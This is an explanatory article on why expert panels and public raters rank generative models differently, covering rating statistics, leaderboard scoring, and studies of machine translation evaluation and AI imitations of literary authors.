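# Expert panels and public raters in the evaluation of generative models: when and why their rankings differ

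## How raters' judgements become a ranking, and when two rankings differ

Generative models are programs that produce text, images, sound or other media on request. Developers and researchers compare them partly with automatic tests, such as exam questions with known answers, and partly by asking people which output is better. These people may be an expert panel, a small group chosen for their training or professional practice in the field of the outputs, or public raters, who are not selected for expertise. Public raters include paid crowd workers, recruited readers and listeners, and visitors who vote on a website. The two groups sometimes rank the same models differently, and the choice between them has consequences. For example, companies test unreleased models under codenames on Arena, which runs a widely used public leaderboard, a published ranking of models by score. Arena's *FAQ*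 tells visitors that their votes can influence which of those models go forward.

Evaluators use human judgement when a task has no answer key. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) argued in *Chatbot Arena*, which described the site that later became Arena, that a definitive right answer is hard to establish for many complex tasks and sometimes unattainable. Tasks with partly checkable answers also need human judgement. In *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked users to compare data analyses written by AI systems, and noted that two reports can reach sound conclusions but differ in clarity, chart quality and practical use.

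### Who the raters are

"Expert" has no fixed meaning in this literature, so a finding that experts disagree with the public is hard to interpret without knowing the experts' training. Chiang and colleagues used graduate students at UC Berkeley as experts to check public votes. The 36 "experts in writing" hired for *RAVEL* (2026), a study of machine-written text, all had at least a bachelor's degree, and seven came from engineering subjects. The expert in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) was a PhD student who had done the same labelling task before. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) was much stricter, using professional translators who had to pass an editing test and an interview. In medical evaluations, the word usually means a licensed physician.

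Public raters are just as mixed a group. Chiang and colleagues expected their voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers with an interest in language models, who do not represent the general population. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,915 native speakers of Indian languages to judge synthetic speech. Each of them first passed a listening test and then received training, which places them somewhere between the general public and professionals.

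Published papers often make it hard to tell what kind of rater did the work. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, audited 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. Authors frequently reported how they recruited raters and what expertise the raters had, but often left out training, language proficiency and figures for agreement between raters, especially in studies that evaluate models.

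### Rating scales

Raters can score each output separately on a rating scale, usually a Likert scale from 1 to 5. The system with the highest average score ranks first. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, examined what this averaging assumes about raters and found that the assumptions often fail. One problem is that some raters are stricter than others. On a scale from 0 to 100, one rater may keep every score below 10 while another never goes under 90, so a system's average depends on how strict its raters were as well as on the quality of its outputs.

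Rounding is a less obvious problem, and it can reverse a preference. Suppose a rater privately values every text from system X at 2.9, half the texts from system Y at 3.1, and the other half at 2.1. Y averages 2.6, so the rater prefers X. If the rater rounds up to whole points, X scores 3 every time, while Y scores 4 on half its texts and 3 on the rest, so Y ranks higher with an average of 3.5. This kind of reversal requires the two systems to be less than a point apart, but that is common, since most new systems improve only slightly on the last one.

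Whole groups can differ in strictness too, and this produces the first of two very different kinds of disagreement. Take three systems, with average scores from an expert panel and from two imaginary sets of public raters:

| Raters | System A | System B | System C | Order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert panel | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | A, B, C |
| Lenient public | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 | A, B, C |
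| Public with another favourite | 4.0 | 4.5 | 3.5 | B, A, C |

The lenient public scores every system 1.5 points higher than the experts do. This level difference does not affect which system anyone should pick. The public in the last row ranks B above A, which is an order difference, so someone following the experts would choose a different model from someone following the public. A study that reports only that "experts gave lower scores" has shown a level difference, but not whether the order differs.

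The standard measure of how far two orders match is Spearman's rho, a rank correlation that runs from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 to 1 (identical). When there are no ties,

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)),

where n is the number of systems and d is the difference between a system's two ranks. The lenient public in the table agrees with the experts at rho = 1. The other public has swapped the top two systems, so the squared differences add up to 2 and rho = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. With so few systems the number is very coarse: three systems allow only four values of rho, and two people ranking them at random would agree perfectly one time in six. Ties cause trouble as well. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, point out that a five-point scale applied to 100 items forces many of them to share a rank, and statisticians dispute how well rank correlations cope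 with that. Rho suits a list of systems better than a pile of individually scored outputs.

### Pairwise comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

Raters can also choose the better of two outputs instead of scoring each one. Chiang and colleagues chose this method because they could not hold tens of thousands of strangers to one rubric, a written list of criteria with points attached. A strict rater and a lenient rater can cast the same vote, so differences in strictness do not affect the result.

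What remains is a heap of wins and losses, in which some systems have faced stronger opponents than others. The Bradley–Terry model turns the heap into one score per system. It assigns each system a strength, and the odds that one system beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. If A beats B at odds of 2:1 and B beats C at 3:1, the model predicts that A beats C at 6:1, even if no rater ever compared A with C. A fitting program searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. With θ for the natural logarithm of a system's strength,

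P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B))).

Leaderboards stretch these values onto a more readable scale borrowed from chess. In the version that *ArtifactArena* (2026) uses, a system's rating is R = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × θ, which gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)).

A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, or a win in about 91% of comparisons. Leads among the top models are much smaller. In September 2026 Arena listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 1506, Z.ai's GLM-5.3-flash at 1475 and Google's small Gemma 3 12B at 1342. Voters would be expected to prefer Claude to GLM, which it leads by 31 points, in about 54% of comparisons, and to Gemma, which it leads by 164, in 72%.

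The model's predictions depend only on the differences between ratings. Adding 100 points to every system changes no prediction, and the figure of 1000 is a convention. So if a researcher fits the model once to experts' votes and once to public votes, the order of the systems and the gaps between them can be compared across the two lists, but the level of the ratings cannot. A system with 1200 points in one list and 1300 in the other does not show that the second group judged more generously.

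Arena originally used Elo ratings, the chess method that adjusts a score after every game and gives recent games more weight. That makes sense for a player who improves, but most language models stay the same after release, and the site had the full history of votes. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) therefore announced a move to Bradley–Terry, which ignores the order of the votes and counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. The ratings became more stable, though they are still uncertain. Arena now prints a "rank spread" beside each model, the best and worst rank that the confidence intervals allow, because neighbours on the list are often practically tied.

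Pairwise voting has its own limitations. A vote records which output won but not by how much. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky give the example of a system that wins more than half its comparisons but occasionally fails catastrophically, so many people would rather use the system it usually beats. A single score per system also cannot represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

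### Disagreement from noise

Two rankings can differ although the two groups have exactly the same taste. Raters misread, get tired, or happen to draw an odd example, and another sample from the same group would have produced somewhat different averages. Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of scores that comes from stable differences between the things rated, as opposed to error of this sort. It runs from 0 to 1. If the errors of two panels are independent, then

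observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of panel 1 × reliability of panel 2).

If experts and the public have identical tastes, the true correlation between their scores is 1. But if the experts' scores have a reliability of 0.8 and the public's 0.5, the observed correlation will be only √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.63.

The effect is large in real data. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, randomly split the raters in each of four existing datasets into two halves, so that both halves came from the same population. The halves' ratings correlated at 0.80 on one collection of speech clips, 0.73 on films, 0.50 on the emotional intensity of songs and 0.30 on a second collection of speech clips. If the two halves of that last dataset had been labelled "experts" and "public", the groups would have seemed to disagree deeply.

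Cumlin's figures concern single clips, films and songs. A ranking of systems averages over many outputs from each system, which removes much of the noise, so the formula should use the reliability of those averages. Researchers can also estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the formula's square root. With the reliabilities above, an observed correlation of 0.50 would become about 0.79. That estimate is only as good as the two reliabilities, which are themselves guesses when panels are small.

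### Why a quarrelsome crowd can still rank well

Studies usually report how far raters within a group agree, and for public raters the number is often low. Raw percentages are a poor guide here, because people agree by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two raters give the same verdict on 80% of pairs. If each picks either system half the time, chance would produce 50% agreement, and kappa is 0.6. If one system is so strong that both raters pick it 85% of the time, chance would produce 74.5% agreement, and kappa falls to about 0.22. Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, works with any number of raters and can treat ratings of 1 and 2 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 4. Both statistics count disagreement as error, but Elangovan and colleagues object that the answer to a question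 such as "how readable is this?" depends on perception, so people may differ without anyone being wrong.

A low figure for individuals also tells us little about the group's average. Independent errors partly cancel, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives the rate at which they do so. If single raters have reliability r, the mean of k raters has reliability

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

If the correlation between any two raters is only r = 0.10, the mean of 50 raters has a reliability of 5/5.9, or about 0.85. The mean of three experts who are individually five times as reliable, at 0.50, reaches only 0.75. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) reports a similar effect in ratings of second-language speech. Eighty trained raters scored the same 140 samples, and any two of them correlated at only 0.39 on average, yet the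 mean of all eighty had a reliability of about 0.98.

The formula assumes that raters are interchangeable and that their errors are independent. If every crowd worker prefers longer answers, adding more workers makes their average reflect that preference more consistently. A group's scores can therefore be highly consistent but measure the wrong thing. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found what looks like an example in SummEval, a collection in which three experts and five crowd workers scored the same 1,600 news summaries, written by 16 systems from 100 articles. On coherence, the experts' mean score had a reliability of 0.79 and the crowd's 0.83. With those reliabilities, two panels with the same taste would correlate at about 0.81, but these two correlated at 0.04.

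So noise cannot explain the SummEval gap. Narayanan found that the system that wrote the summary accounted for 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores, but only about 1% of the variation in the crowd's, no more than chance. The source article accounted for 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowd's scores. The crowd workers agreed with one another, but their agreement was no use for ranking systems. The level of agreement within a crowd, high or low, therefore doesn't show whether its ranking is useful.

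We can't tell from SummEval how much of the gap between experts and crowd workers comes from who the raters were and how much from the rating procedure. Both panels had the same instructions, but the experts rated twice, and the second time they could see each other's first scores. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.41 to 0.71 between the rounds. The crowd workers rated once, alone, and reached 0.49, which is higher than the experts' first-round score. Because the experts' errors were no longer independent in the second round, 0.71 probably overstates their reliability.

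### What a fair comparison needs

Experts and public raters may rank models differently because one group notices flaws that the other misses, or because both notice the same things but value them differently. Neither explanation is well supported unless the study gave both groups the same task. Both should judge the same outputs, since a model may do well on prompts from hobbyists and badly on prompts from specialists.

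The two groups of raters should also answer the same question. Chiang and colleagues told their graduate students to check facts carefully with a search engine, which took three to five minutes per comparison. Ordinary voters had no such instruction, so some of any gap between the groups would reflect the checking rather than the training. By contrast, *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) gave communication scholars the same criteria, scale and questions as crowd workers. *Beyond Prompts* had a second tier of 82 assessors rate translations both side by side and one at a time, which shows the effect of changing the format while keeping the same pool of raters.

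Model names should be hidden from both groups, because raters can favour a model for its famous name. Sun and colleagues hid the names until the vote and randomly assigned the two analyses to positions A and B, which also guards against raters favouring whichever comes first. Raters should not see one another's verdicts either, as SummEval shows.

Finally, each side needs enough raters, and the noisier they are, the more it needs. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of machine drawing, uses the Spearman–Brown formula to set the number. Reaching a reliability of 0.75 takes 3 × (1 − r) / r raters, rounded up, where r is the reliability of a single rater. That gives three raters when r is 0.50 and 27 when it is 0.10. Expert panels often have only two or three members because experts are expensive, and a panel that small may fall short even if its members are good. Ranking a whole leaderboard takes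 more raters. Anand and colleagues drew smaller and smaller samples from their 120,000 comparisons of speech systems and checked when the ranking stopped matching the full one. To keep rho at 0.95 or above for five or seven systems, they needed 100 to 200 listeners and, with 200 listeners, about 1,000 different sentences. Samples of that size largely settled the order, but left the scores and small gaps between neighbouring systems uncertain.

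## Machine translation: professional translators and crowd workers

One machine translation study meets most of these conditions. In 2021, a team at Google had crowd workers and professional translators score the same translations on the same scale, and had a second group of professionals judge them by a more detailed method. The translations came from the yearly competition run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), in which research groups and companies translate the same unseen texts and human raters decide the official ranking.

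In 2020, WMT's raters scored each segment (one or more sentences) from 0 to 100. For English-to-German translations, the raters were researchers and translators, who saw the English original. For Chinese-to-English translations, they were crowd workers, who compared the output with a human translation instead of the Chinese original. By then, critics had already blamed poor evaluation for premature claims that machines translated as well as people.

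In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) re-rated ten sets of translations in each of these two directions, covering 1,418 segments for English–German and 2,000 for Chinese–English. Most of the sets came from the competition's best machine systems, but three of the German sets and two of the English sets were human translations. The professional raters did not know which sets were human.

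### How MQM turns errors into a score

The detailed method was Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework that came out of two EU research projects. An MQM rater never gives an overall score. Working through a document in order, with the source beside the translation, the rater does the following:

1. Highlight each error in the text. If a segment has more than five, mark the five most severe.
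2. Give each error a category, such as accuracy (mistranslations, omissions, additions), fluency (grammar, spelling, punctuation), terminology, style, or local conventions for things like names and dates.
3. Give each error a severity. A major error could confuse or mislead the reader, a minor one is noticeable but harmless to the meaning, and a neutral mark records a matter of taste.

Each mark then carries a fixed penalty:

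| Error | Penalty |
| --- | --- |
| Whole segment too garbled to list its errors | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Neutral mark | 0 |

Suppose a Chinese sentence means "The central bank lowered its interest rate on Tuesday, surprising most analysts", and a system produces "Central bank raised its interest rate on Tuesday , surprising most analysts." A rater marks "raised" as a major mistranslation (5), the missing "The" as a minor grammar error (1) and the stray space before the comma as minor punctuation (0.1), for a total of 6.1. If a second rater overlooks the missing article and gives 5.1, and a third also finds the phrasing awkward and gives 7.1, the segment's score is the average of the three, 6.1. The system's score is the average over all its segments, and lower is better. Someone skimming this translation for readable English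 might object to the article and the comma but miss the mistranslation, which reverses the sentence's meaning.

Freitag and colleagues based the error weights more on statistics than on any theory of which errors bother readers. The MQM standard's recommended penalty for a major error was 10. They tried values from 1 to 10 on resampled data and chose 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking with the ability to distinguish the systems.

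### Raters, methods and rankings

The study allows a comparison of four sets of ratings, since WMT's original scores were also available:

| Ratings | Raters | Method | Ratings per segment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WMT, English–German | 100 researchers and translators | Score from 0 to 100 | 0.47 |
| WMT, Chinese–English | 115 crowd workers | Score from 0 to 100, against a human translation | 0.86 |
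| Crowd scale | 276 crowd workers (German), 70 (English) | Score from 0 to 6 | 1 |
| Professional scale | 6 professional translators per direction | Score from 0 to 6 | 3 |
| MQM | 6 other professional translators per direction | Marked errors | 3 |

Freitag and colleagues treated MQM as the standard and compared the others with it. The ranks they published give these values of Spearman's rho:

| Compared with MQM | English–German | Chinese–English |
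| --- | --- | --- |
| WMT | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| Crowd scale | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| Professional scale | 0.99 | above 0.99 |

The two groups of professionals had no members in common and used very different methods, yet they put the systems in almost the same order. WMT's official order for Chinese–English had essentially nothing to do with theirs. Some of the moves were large:

| Translation | WMT | Crowd scale | Professional scale | MQM |
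| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *English–German* | | | | |
| Human-B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Human-A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human-P | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Online-B | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| *Chinese–English* | | | | |
| Human-A | not rated | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Human-B | 9 (last) | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| THUNLP | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| DiDi_NLP | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Both professional groups ranked every human translation above every machine translation. WMT's raters, by contrast, put the human translation Human-P last. Linguists had produced it by rewording existing German translations as freely as they could. Freitag and colleagues concluded that crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easier to check, and that having to mark specific errors stops raters from marking a translation down for being free. But WMT's German raters included translators, and the crowd workers placed Human-P fifth, so crowd workers'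 preference for literal translation can't fully explain WMT's ranking.

In the English–German MQM ratings, machine translations averaged 2.4 penalty points per segment against 0.8 for the two ordinary human translations, and most of the difference came from mistranslated words and phrases. Human translators did worse in a few categories. They more often added material that was not in the source, and in Chinese–English they also left more out, perhaps because they gave up some accuracy to make the text read well.

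### Separating expertise from protocol

The low correlation between WMT and MQM cannot be attributed simply to the difference between crowd workers and experts, because too much else changed at the same time. WMT used a different scale, collected fewer ratings, and had different documents rated for different systems. Its Chinese–English raters worked from a reference translation. The choice of average also affected the rankings. DeepMind's system came first for Chinese–English on WMT's raw scores but sixth after WMT adjusted for each rater's strictness.

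The 0-to-6 scale gives a cleaner test of expertise, because crowd workers and professionals both used it on the same segments. Their rankings agreed closely in English–German, with a rho of 0.94, but much less in Chinese–English, where rho was about 0.34. The crowd's ten Chinese–English averages were also close together near the top of the scale, from 4.83 to 5.11, while the professionals' ranged from 3.89 to 4.34. A little noise can reorder averages that close, and the crowd had only one rating per segment, while the professionals had three. Expertise therefore probably mattered in Chinese–English, but the size of its effect can't be determined from this study.

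Moving from the professionals' simple scale to MQM hardly changed the ranking, but it widened the gap between people and machines. Freitag and colleagues reported that only MQM revealed a large gap, and the Chinese–English scores support this. The best machine translation fell short of a perfect score by 19% more than the best human one on the simple scale, and its penalty was 47% higher under MQM. The contrast is weaker in English–German, where the machine's shortfall was already 2.4 times the human's on the simple scale and 2.7 times under MQM. These ratios are rough because points on the two scales don't mean the same thing.

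If Google had compared only crowd workers using a simple scale with professionals using MQM, it would have attributed the whole difference in their results to expertise. But part of the gap between the scores for human and machine translation came from making raters look for errors one by one.

Professionals using MQM also differed in strictness, with the strictest Chinese–English rater giving penalties 79% higher than the most lenient. This had little effect on the ranking because each rater judged all ten systems on the same documents. On individual segments, the MQM scores and the professionals' simple scores agreed only moderately.

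### Automatic metrics against human raters

Developers usually test translation systems with automatic metrics, programs that score an output, often by comparing it with a human translation. WMT runs a separate contest for these metrics, won by those that best match human ratings. Freitag and colleagues replaced WMT's ratings with MQM scores and found that nearly all the metrics matched the MQM scores better than WMT's own raters did.

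The comparison uses Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they reverse. For machine systems alone, the average metric had a tau of 0.64 with MQM in English–German and 0.44 in Chinese–English. The published ranks give 0.33 and 0.29 for WMT's raters. Crowd workers on the 0-to-6 scale reached 0.81 and 0.14, above the average metric in English–German but far below it in Chinese–English. With only seven or eight machine systems per direction, the Chinese–English figures could easily be due to chance.

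The metrics also did poorly on human translations. When the researchers added these to the list, the average metric's tau with MQM fell to 0.12 and 0.16. The metrics could rank machine systems against one another but did not give the human translations higher scores, although they were better.

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair at WMT's 2025 competition, but human raters placed it well below the best systems. Some competitors had trained their systems to score well on one of the metrics used in that ranking, which makes a high score weak evidence of quality.

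### Who rates for WMT now

WMT has since moved towards error marking and away from ordinary crowd workers. In 2025 it used MQM for two language pairs and Error Span Annotation (ESA) for the rest. ESA is a simplified version of MQM in which raters mark errors as major or minor, without categorizing them further, and then score the segment from 0 to 100. The ranking uses only this score. Marking the errors first is meant to help raters score more carefully.

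Kocmi and colleagues call the 2025 raters professional annotators, but their backgrounds varied widely. Professional translators did the MQM ratings. Translators with 3 to 25 years of experience rated Icelandic, and a university group that included students rated Czech. What the labelling company Toloka calls a paid expert crowd rated six languages, including Russian and Egyptian Arabic. This crowd consisted of bilingual native speakers who had performed well on Toloka's platform. Translators did not always agree with each other more than crowd workers did. Agreement was 0.96 among Toloka's three Arabic raters and 0.23 among the 39 translators and linguists who rated Chinese, though these figures are hard to compare because the languages and texts differed.

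Human translators no longer reliably rank first. In 2025, their work was rated best or indistinguishable from the best for only six of 15 language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall.

WMT (2026) planned to have people rate every submission that year except obviously broken ones, instead of using metrics to choose the finalists. It also switched to a contrastive format, in which raters see several translations of a text at once. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues had tested this format with professional translators on English–Japanese in *Contrastive ESA* (2026). Showing three translations at a time cut the average time per segment from 78 to 54 seconds and brought different raters' scores slightly closer together.

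The format also changed the human translation's rank, although the raters came from the same pool throughout. It ranked fifth of ten when they saw one translation at a time, and third when they saw three or four. The margins were small, but if professionals had used one format and a crowd the other, a change like this would have looked like a difference in expertise. Future WMT data will be less useful for comparing machines with people. Many language pairs in 2026 have no human reference, and according to WMT's call for automatic evaluators (WMT, 2026), the existing references are machine translations that people have edited or software has selected.

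### Trained and untrained raters on recent systems

The best recent evidence on whether the two kinds of rater still disagree comes from English–Russian translation. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) compared WMT's ratings of eight entries from the 2024 competition, one of them human, with ratings from two new groups. In-house raters, who were native Russian speakers with good English but no required training in translation, used ESA. Thirteen professional translators used RATE, the team's own protocol, which has five levels of severity and scores accuracy and fluency separately. Most of the team worked at Yandex, whose system was among the eight entries.

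| | WMT raters | In-house raters | Professional translators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median time per segment | 34 seconds | 2.5 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Errors marked per segment | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Groups of systems told apart | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Rank of the human translation | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Rho with the professionals' ranking | 0.88 | 0.90 | – |

All three groups ranked the same three systems at the bottom, in the same order. They disagreed about the systems at the top, where WMT's ratings could not separate seven of the eight entries. WMT's raters and the in-house raters used nearly the same protocol, yet the in-house group marked five times as many errors. Popov and colleagues take this as a sign that choosing the right annotators may matter more than choosing the right protocol. The in-house group also took four times as long and had extra examples of Russian errors in its guidelines,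 so care and preparation may explain the difference as much as ability does.

The professionals' own ranking still depended on the scoring method. The human translation came first by 0.07 points out of 100 when their accuracy and fluency scores were averaged. When the errors they had marked were converted into MQM penalties, the human translation fell to third, behind the systems from Dubformer and Anthropic. Popov and colleagues suggest this is because the best machines may now be more accurate than human translators but less fluent. In 2020, by contrast, counting errors had widened the human lead.

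*Beyond Prompts*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, removed one of the confounds by giving professionals and untrained assessors the same RATE protocol. For 300 source texts with two translations each, it measured how often a rater's marked errors favoured the same translation as a professional's. Another professional agreed 75.3% of the time. Untrained assessors agreed 68.0% of the time when they saw both translations together and 65.0% when they saw them one by one. On this measure, the gap between professionals and untrained assessors was about seven points, and the gap between the two formats was three.

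WMT's raters agreed with the professionals on only 42.7% of pairs, which is worse than a coin flip. This may be because they marked so few errors that many pairs ended in a tie, rather than because they preferred the wrong translations. They found 12% of the errors that a professional marked, while the side-by-side assessors found 39% and a second professional found 47%. When WMT's raters did mark something, a professional had usually marked it too. Most of their disagreement therefore seems to come from missing errors, with little sign that they saw the same errors and considered them less serious.

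Even here, the effect of training can't be separated from the effect of effort. For the same amount of work under the same protocol, the professionals took more than twice as many hours as the assessors and cost about seven and a half times as much. Nobody has yet tested whether assessors with twice the time would close the gap. A language model may now close it more cheaply. With short instructions and two worked examples, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the professionals on 74.7% of pairs, almost as often as they agreed with one another.

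## Fiction: trained writers and general readers

Fiction has no source text to check it against, as a translation does, so when trained writers and ordinary readers disagree about a story, it is harder to attribute the disagreement to mistakes that one side missed. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had both kinds of reader judge the same pairs of texts. They were interested in copyright because authors are suing AI companies for training models on their books, and US courts will ask whether the copying harms the market for the originals. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analysis and departed from that plan only in minor ways.

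### Fifty authors, imitated by people and by machines

The experts were 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes, such as the Iowa Writers' Workshop. Nearly all held or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), usually the highest American degree in the subject.

Five doctoral students in English literature helped choose 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. Three trained writers imitated each author, producing 150 human excerpts. For each excerpt, the writer received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style, and a detailed summary of one further passage, then wrote their own version of that passage in up to 450 words, with no time limit, for $75. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro each wrote 50 excerpts from the same instructions. Each human excerpt was then paired with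 one AI excerpt.

A second round used fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model on a chosen set of texts. Chakrabarty and colleagues bought the complete works of 30 living authors from the list and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o described what happened in each passage. The researchers then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn such descriptions into that author's prose. They left the passage that the writers had imitated out of the training data. Each of the 30 fine-tuned models wrote one excerpt, which was compared with all three human excerpts for that author.

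The same 28 writers and 516 general readers judged the pairs. The general readers, recruited through the research recruitment site Prolific, were college graduates born and living in the United States or the United Kingdom. Nobody knew which excerpt came from a machine, and the order was random. For quality, readers chose the excerpt that was better written overall. For fidelity, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the excerpt that better captured its style. Three MFA writers judged each pair, along with 19 general readers in the first round and 21 in the second, making 10,920 judgements in total. Readers also had to explain each choice in two or three sentences. The researchers excluded people who spent under 30 seconds on a comparison or had AI write their explanations.

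### Results for prompted and fine-tuned models

Chakrabarty and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A group that picks the AI excerpt 75% of the time has odds of 0.75/0.25 = 3 of picking AI, and odds of 0.25/0.75 = 1/3 of picking the human text. An odds ratio (OR) divides one set of odds by another, so here it would be 3 divided by 1/3, or 9. If p is the share of choices that go to AI,

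OR = [p / (1 − p)] / [(1 − p) / p] = (p / (1 − p))².

An odds ratio (OR) of 1 means no preference, and higher values favour AI. Because this ratio is the square of the ordinary odds, it makes preferences look stronger than they are. An OR of 0.13 corresponds to choosing the human excerpt about 73% of the time, or odds of less than three to one, though the study describes the preference as roughly eightfold.

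The table gives each odds ratio with the share of choices it implies:

| | MFA readers: OR | MFA readers: chose AI | General readers: OR | General readers: chose AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality, prompted AI | 0.13 | 27% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Quality, fine-tuned AI | 1.87 | 58% | 5.42 | 70% |
| Fidelity, prompted AI | 0.16 | 29% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Fidelity, fine-tuned AI | 8.16 | 74% | 16.65 | 80% |

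When the models worked only from a prompt, the MFA readers rated the human texts higher on quality, while the general readers rated the models' texts higher. On fidelity, the MFA readers again preferred the human texts, but the general readers were evenly split.

After fine-tuning, both groups ranked AI and human writing in the same order. They preferred AI on both quality and fidelity, the general readers by a wider margin. The MFA readers' preference on quality was modest. The 95% confidence interval for their odds ratio was 1.16 to 3.02, equivalent to choosing AI between 52% and 63% of the time. Their preference on fidelity was much clearer.

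The general readers agreed very little with one another. With prompted AI, their kappa (agreement corrected for chance) was 0.08 on quality and 0.10 on fidelity, compared with 0.41 and 0.58 for the MFA readers. With fine-tuned AI, it was 0.12 on quality and 0.26 on fidelity, compared with 0.67 and 0.54 for the MFA readers.

Noise of this kind can't explain the gap between the groups. If the general readers had been guessing, they would have chosen AI about 50% of the time, but on quality they chose it 57% of the time in the first round. In the second round, they were further from 50% than the MFA readers were. Their greater number also made up for much of the disagreement. If we treat kappa as the reliability of a single reader, the Spearman–Brown formula gives 19 general readers a combined reliability of about 0.62 on the quality of prompted texts, compared with 0.68 for three MFA readers.

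### What the MFA readers disliked

After fine-tuning, general readers liked the AI writing more, and MFA readers switched from preferring the human writing to preferring the AI writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues suspected that prompted models have recognizable stylistic habits that put trained readers off, and tested this with Pangram, a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. Another detector, GPTZero, flagged 91% of the prompted excerpts and none of the fine-tuned ones.

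In the first round, MFA readers tended to reject the texts that Pangram flagged. Going from the lowest Pangram score to the highest cut the odds that they would choose an excerpt by a factor of about 7.5 on quality and 6.3 on fidelity. General readers showed no such aversion. This finding adds little to the main result because Pangram flagged nearly all the prompted AI texts and none of the human ones, so its score was almost a label for who wrote the text. The two factors are the reciprocals of the study's main odds ratios, 0.13 for quality and 0.16 for fidelity.

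The researchers then looked for features that might explain the aversion, using mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a statistical link runs through a third quantity. The density of clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link between Pangram's score and the MFA readers' choices, and clichés and two other measures of style together accounted for 25.4%. After fine-tuning, the share due to clichés fell to 1.3%, indistinguishable from zero. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had removed the machine's stylistic habits rather than hidden them.

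Clichés therefore seem to explain part of the link, but about three quarters of it remains unexplained. The second-round figure is also weak evidence because, with about one text in 30 flagged, Pangram's scores hardly varied.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compared the reasons that the 28 MFA writers and 131 general readers gave for their preferences. General readers liked writing that flowed well and was easy to follow, and they often called a text moving or beautiful without explaining what made it so. The MFA writers gave longer explanations, averaging 126 words against 79, and quoted specific lines more often. They discussed the narrator's point of view, the characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. One general reader complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for very long sentences.

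Sometimes both groups noticed the same quality but weighted it differently. In a pair of excerpts about a character called Kant, an MFA reader and a general reader both remarked on the second excerpt's informal voice. The MFA reader liked it because it revealed the character's humour and self-deprecation. The general reader had to reread it, and preferred the simpler language of the first excerpt. The readers' explanations are less useful for finding differences in detection, because a reader who doesn't mention a flaw may have missed it or may not have minded it.

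The groups could also prefer the same passage for different reasons. Both an MFA reader and a general reader preferred a fine-tuned model's imitation of Marilynne Robinson, which begins "Craving and its indulgence are really one and the same thing." The general reader picked out a beautiful image of a wild berry. The MFA reader explained how a series of similarly structured clauses gave the passage its rhythm.

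Trained readers did not always apply the standards they believed in. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them which excerpts were AI-generated. One said they had been "looking primarily for just readability" and might have chosen the easier text over the more unusual one. The writers knew by then that they had preferred AI-generated excerpts, so this explanation may partly be hindsight.

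### Weaknesses in the comparison

The MFA readers had also written the human excerpts. None judged their own work, but they were judging writers with similar training and may have favoured a familiar kind of prose, which could explain some of their first-round preference for human writing. The effect can't have been overwhelming, because in the second round the same readers preferred the machine's writing to their peers'.

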